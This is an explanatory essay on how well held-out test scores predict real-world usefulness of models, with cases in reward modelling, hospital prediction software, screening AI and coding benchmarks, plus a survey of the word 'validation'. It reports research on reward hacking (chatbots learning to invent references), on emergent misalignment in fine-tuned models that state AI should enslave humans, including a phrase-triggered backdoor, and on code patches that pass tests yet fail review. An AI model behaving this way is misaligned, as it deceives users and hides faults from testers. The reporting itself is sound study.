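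Held-out accuracy is hard to interpret when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. Suppose that two reward models each rank 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly. The first makes its mistakes on pairs where both answers are about equally good, while the second makes them on pairs where the worse answer contains invented references, which it scores too highly. A chatbot trained on the second may learn to invent references all the time, because training moves it towards whatever the reward model overrates. An error that affected a tenth of the held-out pairs could then affect most of the chatbot's answers.

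Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they selected answers more and more strongly by a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then often fell. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they fitted the gain in the large model's score with the formula:

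d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original chatbot's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = a/(2b), and further selection beyond that point makes the answers worse by the large model's standard. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that held-out loss was still informative, because reward models with equal held-out loss withstood this kind of selection about equally well, even if they differed in size and amount of training data.

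Later results were less favourable to held-out scores. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also used an artificial judge. They found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it, and reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gave one reason. Accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, but training also needs the scores to differ noticeably among the answers the chatbot is likely to give. They proved that training is very slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of those answers, even if it ranks every pair correctly, so a less accurate reward model could be the better choice.

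A better held-out test can recover some of the connection between held-out scores and performance in use. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, uses new questions from people and typically asks a reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Scores on this test were a good guide to how well a reward model would select among a chatbot's answers. They were a less reliable guide to the results of training a chatbot on the reward model, which also depended on whether the two had been built from related models. A reward model can therefore suit one use and not another, and a developer can't determine which from its accuracy alone.

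### Narrow training with wide effects

Held-out cases usually resemble the training cases, so they may not reveal changes in behaviour on entirely different tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a chatbot model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

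The researchers also trained comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not change in this way. Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the flaws in order to teach a security class. That model also gave almost no hostile answers, so the code alone can't explain the effect, and the context in which the code appeared must have mattered.

On held-out coding requests, the model trained on insecure code produced flawed code more than 80% of the time. A developer who wanted such code would have counted this as a success, and nothing in the figure showed that the model's answers about other subjects had changed. Betley and colleagues compared models by their rate of flawed code and their answers to questions, not by held-out loss. They therefore did not show that two models with equal held-out loss can differ in this way, so their experiment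 is weaker evidence about models with equal scores than the experiment with 100 copies of BERT.

Other researchers, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), soon produced the effect without training on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, they produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which is very small for a chatbot. In all these experiments the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects.

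Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It gave hostile answers to other questions only when they contained that phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked about many subjects well outside the training data and found nothing wrong.

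## Studies of systems in use in hospitals and software projects

The researchers who tested BERT and the CoinRun agents chose the conditions in which the models failed. Researchers who study systems in use check whether a model serves the purpose it was installed for. Hospitals suit such studies because they record what later happens to their patients. In software projects, the evidence comes from maintainers, who regularly decide whether a piece of code is good enough to use.

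### A program that predicted cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use prediction software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these software products. By industry estimates, health systems apply such software to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

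The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. The health system treated this as a prediction of how much care the patient would need. A score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the patient for it.

The program predicted costs well. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A held-out test of the cost predictions would probably not have revealed a problem.

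The same scores predicted health much less well. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Black patients received less care, and cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The reasons may include trouble reaching a clinic and distrust of doctors. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the program had ranked equally sick patients equally, Black patients' share of automatic referrals would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

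This gap comes from the wrong target. Distribution shift can't explain it, because the cost predictions held up on these very patients.

The researchers then trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the patients, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They scored all three on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of these held-out patients whom each model ranked highest.

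| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the label it was trained on, so a team that compared the three by held-out score would pick whichever one had been trained on the label used for scoring. The scores differ by only a few points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. The held-out patients were still useful, because scoring the models on a second label exposed the problem without any new deployment. But choosing the second label required knowing what the programme was for.

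Predicting cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used programs by how accurately they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the sickest. The study did not test that assumption.

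Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label had a much larger effect, even with the same inputs and training process. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

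### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

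Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases it flags against the share of non-cases it flags, at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model from tests at three sites. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse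 than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

Several causes seem to have contributed. One was that Epic had identified its target, sepsis, from billing codes, which hospitals record to be paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

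Distribution shift probably contributed as well. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The Michigan patients came from 2018 and 2019. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

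The model also fit poorly with how staff already worked. Its first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after the doctor it was supposed to warn had acted. Such an input can make a model more accurate on stored records without giving anyone useful warning. It is unclear how much each cause contributed to the drop.

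Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but the choice of threshold cannot explain the model's AUC of 0.63, because AUC measures performance across all thresholds.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this version through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, starting as soon as each had installed it. This time the results were in line with Epic's figures. The new version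 also beat the old one at every site, where the old one ran silently in the background and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
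| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before patients met the criteria for sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

About 13 of every 100 patients flagged at Michigan would go on to develop sepsis. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a flag there is less likely to be right than one in Oregon because sepsis is rarer among its patients. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. This is one reason *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for sepsis, recommends reporting the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct at the thresholds hospitals would really use. Thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

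The 60% figure also does not cover all patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model therefore caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.60 × 0.699).

Alerts are useful if they reach doctors before the doctors notice the problem themselves. Among patients the model flagged correctly, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, depending on the site. This is encouraging, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

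The study labeled an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Because the alerts were live, an alert could prompt doctors to place those orders and so help produce the label that made the alert look correct.

A model can also keep a good score at new hospitals without being tuned for each one. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports that a different model, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, had an AUC of 0.80 in internal testing and 0.81 in external testing. In the external group, none of the patients it rated low-risk died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of those it rated very high-risk. These figures don't show whether patients got better treatment, either.

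### Screening for eye disease and breast cancer

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and doctors can often prevent the resulting blindness if they find the damage early. Google developed a model to detect this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. On 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the model missed far fewer serious cases than the programme's graders but raised slightly more false alarms. All these photographs were good enough to grade.

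Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Before it arrived, nurses had taken the photographs, assessed them with varying skill and sent them to an eye specialist for review. The system was supposed to give a reliable answer on the spot, but it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that they could not darken. Patients whose photographs were rejected could be sent to a specialist elsewhere even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

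The main cause here was workflow. Some distribution shift also contributed, because photographs from busy clinics were worse than those in the development test. The earlier test could not have revealed the problem because it left out ungradable photographs. A team could have included them and counted each rejection as a failure, but it would still have needed to visit clinics to learn how often nurses would take such photographs and what a rejection would mean for a patient.

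The model did remain accurate in the clinic. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every photograph as a precaution. The model was right 94.7% of the time about whether a patient had sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

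This result is compatible with what Beede and colleagues saw, because a system can be more accurate than the available specialists and still be awkward to use. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in a medical journal, noted that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators had no tested solutions. Even a correct referral protects a patient's sight only if she can get to the hospital and be treated there.

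The MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, provides evidence closer to the purpose of screening. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with a model. The model rated each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Earlier tests on stored mammograms had found models of this type about as accurate as an average radiologist. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with the model found 29% more cancers and took 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

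Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The rate of cancers diagnosed between two rounds of screening is a better measure, because screening missed many of them. In 2026 the trial reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with the model and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the lighter workload caused screening to miss many more cancers. In this case, a model that scored well in development did save radiologists time and probably led to earlier diagnosis.

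### How often scores carry over to other hospitals

A systematic review of external testing in radiology gives a better idea of how common such failures are than individual cases do. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 86 algorithms that researchers had tested both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. About four-fifths did worse on the outside data, and almost a quarter of the 86 had a substantial drop of at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

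Distribution shift is the most likely explanation for most of these drops, because an external test usually keeps the same task and a similar kind of label. This also means that external testing often leaves the target unexamined. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public collection of chest images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, the usual treatment. A model trained on these images may learn to detect the tubes rather than the collapsed lung. If another hospital's images also came mostly from treated patients, the model would pass the external test but miss the untreated patients whom doctors most need to find.

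Performance sometimes drops only slightly in outside studies. Epic also sells a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. The company reported an AUC of 0.73 at one site, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found 0.70 across five outside studies, though three of the five had serious weaknesses.

The radiology figure covers only models with published external tests, so it is not a failure rate for all medical models. Many have never been tested externally. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is true of most models for predicting infection after knee replacement. According to Hussein and colleagues, most American hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias. Their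 review also found little guidance on measuring how the models affect patients, as opposed to how accurate they are.

This selection could make failures look more or less common than they are. Researchers have more reason to investigate a system that doctors already complain about, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a routine success. But a company that gets a poor result from an outside test may keep it private, and failures in hospitals that never check will go unnoticed. A field study can establish that a particular system failed, or served its purpose, in the places where researchers looked. As with underspecification, estimating an overall failure rate would require a representative sample of systems, including those nobody suspects.

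### Code that passes its tests

Software developers have a similar problem with AI systems that write code. Until 2026, the best-known measure of such systems was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the AI system gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that a grading program then runs tests that failed before the human developers' fix and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still pass.

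These 500 problems aren't a random sample held out from a model's training data, so the score doesn't estimate performance on the training distribution as a held-out test would. Models may even have trained on these problems, because the projects are public and model developers train on a great deal of public code. But the benchmark raises the same question as held-out testing about what passing a fixed test shows. The tests act as a specification, but a project needs a patch that its maintainers, the people responsible for the code, would be willing to add.

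In 2025, staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed patches that one model had written for 18 fairly large tasks. Somewhat more than a third passed the tests, but none was ready to add to its project without further work. The comparison was small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

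Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, they scored the models 24 points lower than the grading program did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke another part of the program. Better tests could have caught these failures, so they suggest an incomplete specification. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. No one had written tests for these faults, and some would be hard to test automatically. They still matter to maintainers, who will have to read and change the code for years.

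METR's review was easier for the models than ordinary review in some ways and harder in others. For example, the maintainers ignored the patches' lack of new tests, but the models had only one attempt, while a human developer can revise a rejected patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, and newer models might do better. METR also found some sign that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but among models that were the best available when released, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

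Developers use these systems partly to save time, so a maintainer's approval is not the final purpose either. METR tested whether AI tools save time in an experiment published in 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with them. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their projects well.

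Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, concentrating on 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for flaws of every kind. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Later in 2026, it audited a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found broken tests there too.

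METR's study seems to conflict with this. Its maintainers reviewed rejected patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the grading program had rejected a valid patch. But the sample is small, and the true rate could be as high as about 19% by an exact calculation. METR's sample also included patches from older models, which often fail because their code is wrong. OpenAI looked at problems that stronger models failed to solve, and faulty tests are likely to be concentrated there. If a model can solve nearly every problem with sound tests, most of its remaining failures will be on problems with faulty ones.

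A benchmark becomes less informative as models approach the maximum score. Suppose a test requires a function name that isn't in the problem description. A model that reproduces the original fix from its training data will pass, while a model that writes correct code under another name will fail, even though a maintainer would have been equally happy with either patch.

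## Surveys of how papers, reporting rules and laws use the word

The 2026 study of Epic's updated sepsis model has "validation" in its title, although it evaluated a finished model and did not involve choosing between candidates, which is what a machine-learning engineer might expect the word to mean. Readers can misunderstand "validation" in two ways. They may mistake a score from the data developers used for tuning (choosing a model's settings) for the finished model's score, or they may take a good test score as proof that the model serves its purpose. Researchers have counted how often papers' wording invites the first mistake. There is much less evidence about the second, which matters more to the claim that held-out testing is verification against a proxy.

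### A count of 201 papers

The most careful count is in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020). It covers papers on models that diagnose disease from medical images using deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The papers came from two systematic reviews. One had 516 papers from January to August 2018, but Kim and colleagues excluded 274 that did not use deep learning and two more for other reasons. The other had 82 papers, published between 2012 and mid-2019, that compared deep learning with health professionals. After removing 16 papers because the reviews overlapped, they had 306. Of these, 105 did not use "validation" or "validate" for any step in developing the model. That left 201 papers from 125 journals, about three-quarters of them published in 2018.

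Four reviewers, three of them doctors, sorted the papers by what "validation" meant in each. They discussed unclear cases with a fifth person with long experience reviewing and editing papers. They ignored "cross-validation" because it is a fixed term. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 118 papers (58.7%), testing alone in 74 (36.8%), and both in nine (4.5%).

Two papers in the sample use "validation" differently. Zhou and colleagues divided their cases into 400 for training, 45 for validation and 95 for an independent test. Bien and colleagues also had three sets, but they chose the best model on a "tuning set" and measured its performance on a "validation set". A reader who knows only the second usage could mistake a score on Zhou's 45 validation cases for the final result. If a team compared twenty models on 45 cases, and each model was really 80% accurate with errors independent of the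 others', the best model would typically score about 90%. The reader would then overestimate its accuracy by about ten points.

In the survey, the word meant tuning alone in 58.8% of the papers in medical journals and 58.3% of those in other journals. The second group had only 36 papers, so its true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Still, the survey doesn't support attributing the inconsistency to doctors and engineers publishing in different places, and a reader couldn't have used the type of journal to guess the meaning.

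Kim and colleagues did find a weak link between this usage and a journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its articles. Authors used "validation" for testing, alone or along with tuning, in 36% of papers in journals with an impact factor below 5, 50% in journals between 5 and 10, and 56% in those above 10. After adjustment for the papers' other characteristics, the odds of this usage were 2.11 times as high in the middle group as in the lowest (95% interval 1.03 to 4.31, P = 0.042). They were 2.41 times as high in the top group (P = 0.089), which had only 18 papers. Because the researchers tested several characteristics, one result just below the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence. They warn against treating the link as a reason to copy the better-known journals.

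Calling a test "validation" did not guarantee that its data were held out. Of the 201 papers, 68 did not use a separate held-out set to test the finished model, yet 23 of those 68 still used the word "validation" for testing. Some of them may have used cross-validation, which is reasonable for small samples but does not provide a separate test set.

Kim and colleagues worry that mixed usage may exaggerate the performance of these models to readers unfamiliar with machine learning. They acknowledge that they did not measure this effect and suggest that someone should. One way would be to give readers two versions of an abstract that differ only in this word and ask how well they expect the model to work. Without such a study, the count shows only how often readers could have misunderstood the word.

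The count also can't measure how many authors or readers took a good test score to mean that a model was fit for use. The reviewers could assign a paper only to tuning, testing or both, and none of these is validation in the engineering sense. Kim and colleagues insist that a random split is not enough and ask for testing on outside data that represent the patients doctors will use the model on. As in the radiology studies, such testing addresses distribution shift but usually doesn't examine the choice of label.

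### Why medical papers used the word differently

Walston and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. Medical researchers traditionally built models with no settings to tune, so they didn't need a name for tuning data, and "validation" meant checking the finished model. Deep learning brought in a tuning step that was already called "validation", as in Ripley's definitions.

Their main example is a 2016 paper on diabetic retinopathy in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Gulshan and colleagues called their validation set a "tuning set" and their test set a "validation set". Most of them were AI specialists who used the machine-learning terms in other journals, so they probably knew both conventions and chose the one medical readers would expect. Another team that tried to reproduce the study went back to "validation set" and "test set", and noted the change. Anyone who compared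 the two papers' "validation" results would have been comparing one model's final score with the other's tuning score.

Early papers in other leading medical journals were no more consistent. A 2018 paper in *The Lancet* about detecting abnormalities in head scans used "development" and "validation". A 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used "training", "validation" and "testing", and defined each term in an appendix. Walston and colleagues see this as a shift towards machine-learning usage, but a few prominent papers can't establish a trend. The survey by Kim and colleagues is weak evidence of the same shift. "Validation" meant tuning alone in 56% of the papers from 2018 and 68% of the later ones, but there were only 41 later papers, and chance could easily explain the difference.

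### Proposals for other words

Researchers who want to end the confusion have either asked everyone to adopt one of the two meanings or tried to replace the word. Kim and colleagues suggested that journals outside machine learning could reserve "validation" for tuning, though they doubted anyone could enforce a single usage. At the least, they wanted authors to define the word early in each paper, and they hoped reporting guidelines (checklists of what a paper should state) would encourage this.

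Two guidelines addressed the problem in 2024 by moving away from the word "validation". In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of an illness. It replaced a 2015 checklist in which "validation" meant checking a model's performance. They write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", and call the activity "evaluation" instead. The change helps because "we validated the model" suggests that the model passed, which "we evaluated the model" does not. Stone preferred "assessment" for much the same reason fifty years earlier. The article's glossary still includes "internal validation", which it defines as evaluating a model on the population it was developed on, for example with a random split or cross-validation.

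The second guideline is the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), whose original 2020 version used "validation" to mean tuning. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, updated it after 72 experts completed a two-round survey. They discourage "validation" because it is ambiguous and medical readers may take it to mean testing a model against what is "valid" or true. They recommend "tuning" or "model optimization" for choosing settings, "internal testing" for a test on data held out from the training collection, and "external testing" for a test on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Seong Ho Park was an author of this update and of the 2020 survey, which suggested keeping "validation" for tuning.

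The main proposals and usages compare as follows.

| Text | Data for choosing settings | Data for scoring the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* paper on retinopathy, 2016 | Tuning set | Validation set |
| Attempt to reproduce it, 2019 | Validation set | Test set |
| Proposal by Liu and colleagues, 2019 | Tuning set | Validation test set |
| CLAIM, 2020 | Validation (tuning) data | Testing data |
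| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Development data | Evaluation or test data |
| CLAIM update, 2024 | Tuning or model optimization data | Internal or external testing data |

Liu and colleagues made their proposal in one of the two reviews that supplied papers for the 2020 survey. Walston and colleagues prefer "training set", "validation set" and "test set", but accept "tuning set" as an alternative that doctors may find more intuitive. "Tuning set" seems the best of these proposals because it describes what developers do with the data, and readers are unlikely to mistake a tuning score for a final result.

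Readers can't tell from any of these names whether the model is fit for use. The guidelines cover that mostly in other places. Tejani and colleagues ask authors to state what the model is for and how well the data suit that use and the patients concerned. Authors should also explain why they chose the objective function, the quantity that training minimises or maximises, and how closely it matches what the clinical use requires. In a separate item, they are asked to explain why they chose their reference standard, the labels against which they measure the model, and what errors or biases it may have. The update recommends "reference standard" over the more common "ground truth" because "ground truth" suggests that somebody knows the right answer for certain. At the factory, it would suggest that the inspectors know which discs will fail.

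A systems engineer would ask these questions during validation, but a checklist can only make authors report their answers. The makers of the care-management software could have accurately reported that they predicted cost because insurance claims recorded it, and the program would have been just as biased.

Collins and colleagues go a little further in defining evaluation. They want the data to represent the population in whom doctors will use the model, and they include clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the predictions would do more good than harm. Both requirements go beyond a score on a random split, but they still take the recorded outcome as given. Collins and colleagues also mention systematic reviews which found that studies of prediction models are prone to overinterpretation. This may be the nearest thing to evidence about the second misunderstanding, but treating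 a test score as proof of usefulness is only one of many ways to overinterpret a result.

### Whether usage has changed since

Kim and colleagues counted papers only through June 2019, before any of these guidelines appeared. Measuring the guidelines' effect would require repeating the count on papers from 2025 or later. The available evidence is more anecdotal and suggests that the old wording persists.

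*A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* scored 34 imaging studies against the updated CLAIM checklist and found external tests in only 11. It used the terms "internal validation" and "external validation", although the update specifically advises against the second. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray models, also scored studies by CLAIM and reported that none had performed "external validation". These are only two reviews, but both teams worked with the checklist, so they were more likely than most researchers to know its advice. The dental studies met 73% of the checklist's items on average without a single external test, so readers can learn little about a model from a good reporting score.

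Authors often don't use the checklists. *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, a summary from the European Society of Radiology, reports that 12 of 118 papers included a completed CLAIM checklist. In another 70, authors claimed some kind of adherence but didn't include a completed checklist. If these papers are typical, a recommendation in a checklist will change the vocabulary slowly, unless journal editors require authors to follow it.

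### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses "validation" in both senses. Its definitions, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, follow machine-learning usage. "Validation data" are used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and may be a separate set or part of the training set. "Testing data" are used for an independent evaluation that should "confirm the expected performance of that system" before it goes on the market. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these definitions. According to the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the amendment to Article 3 only lengthened the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company sizes.

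The definition of testing data may require more than it first appears to. The same article defines the performance of an AI system as its "ability to achieve its intended purpose", and the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. If we read the three definitions together, testing data is meant to confirm that the system can do its intended job in its intended setting, which is very close to ISO's definition of validation. A score on photographs that the factory had held back at random could not confirm this by itself.

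However, the intended purpose in the Act is the one that the provider, usually the developer, states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It is therefore partly a specification. A company that sells software "to predict medical costs" has an easier test to pass than one that sells the same software "to find the patients who most need help", even though a hospital might use either product for the same job. An engineer validating the system would have to consider that job as well as the provider's description.

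Elsewhere, "validation" seems to have a broader meaning. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17* lists what providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must include in their quality management. The list includes procedures for "design verification" and, separately, "examination, test and validation procedures" to be carried out before, during and after development. Here "validation" can hardly mean only tuning, because there is no model to tune before development. The Act does not define "validation" or "verification" on its own, and its only definition containing "verification" concerns biometric identity checks.

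The activity in the Act that most resembles engineering validation is called "testing in real-world conditions". Article 3 defines it as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. One of its aims is "assessing and verifying the conformity" of the system with the Act. A trial of the brake-disc machine on the working line might therefore be validation to the systems engineer, testing under the Act, and a way of verifying legal conformity.

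### Technical standards and official guidance

Technical standards also use the word in both senses. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), or ISO/IEC 22989, sets out basic vocabulary for ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A later ISO/IEC draft on the robustness of neural networks takes from it a seven-stage life cycle for AI systems. "Validation and verification" comes after design and development and before deployment, which is how a systems engineer would use the words. But ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) follows machine-learning usage in its sections on "test and validation data" and on cross-validation.

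European standards bodies have drafted prEN 18286, a quality-management standard for the AI Act. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, describes it as turning the duties in Article 17 into a framework that auditors can check. The standard's contents list, shown on *prEN 18286*, a page from the Greek standards body ELOT, has a clause on "verification and validation" followed by a separate one on data management. A company that follows the standard will probably have to use "validation" for both a stage of its project and one of its data sets, so defining both meanings at the start would help.

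Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, AESIA, uses the terms inconsistently in its guidance on Article 17, the *Quality management system guideline*. For robustness, the guideline defines verification and validation much as ISO does. A few paragraphs earlier, it describes automated tests that "validate" a model against the accuracy defined in the design, which is verification by the guideline's own definitions. A few pages later, it refers to training, validation and testing data. Some of this may be due to translation, but a company's engineers will have to work out which sense applies in each passage.

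The same guide tells providers to check that the accuracy measure and the objective function suit the system's purpose and risks. This check is validation in Boehm's terms, but AESIA puts it under the control and verification of design.

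## What texts on AI alignment take held-out performance to show

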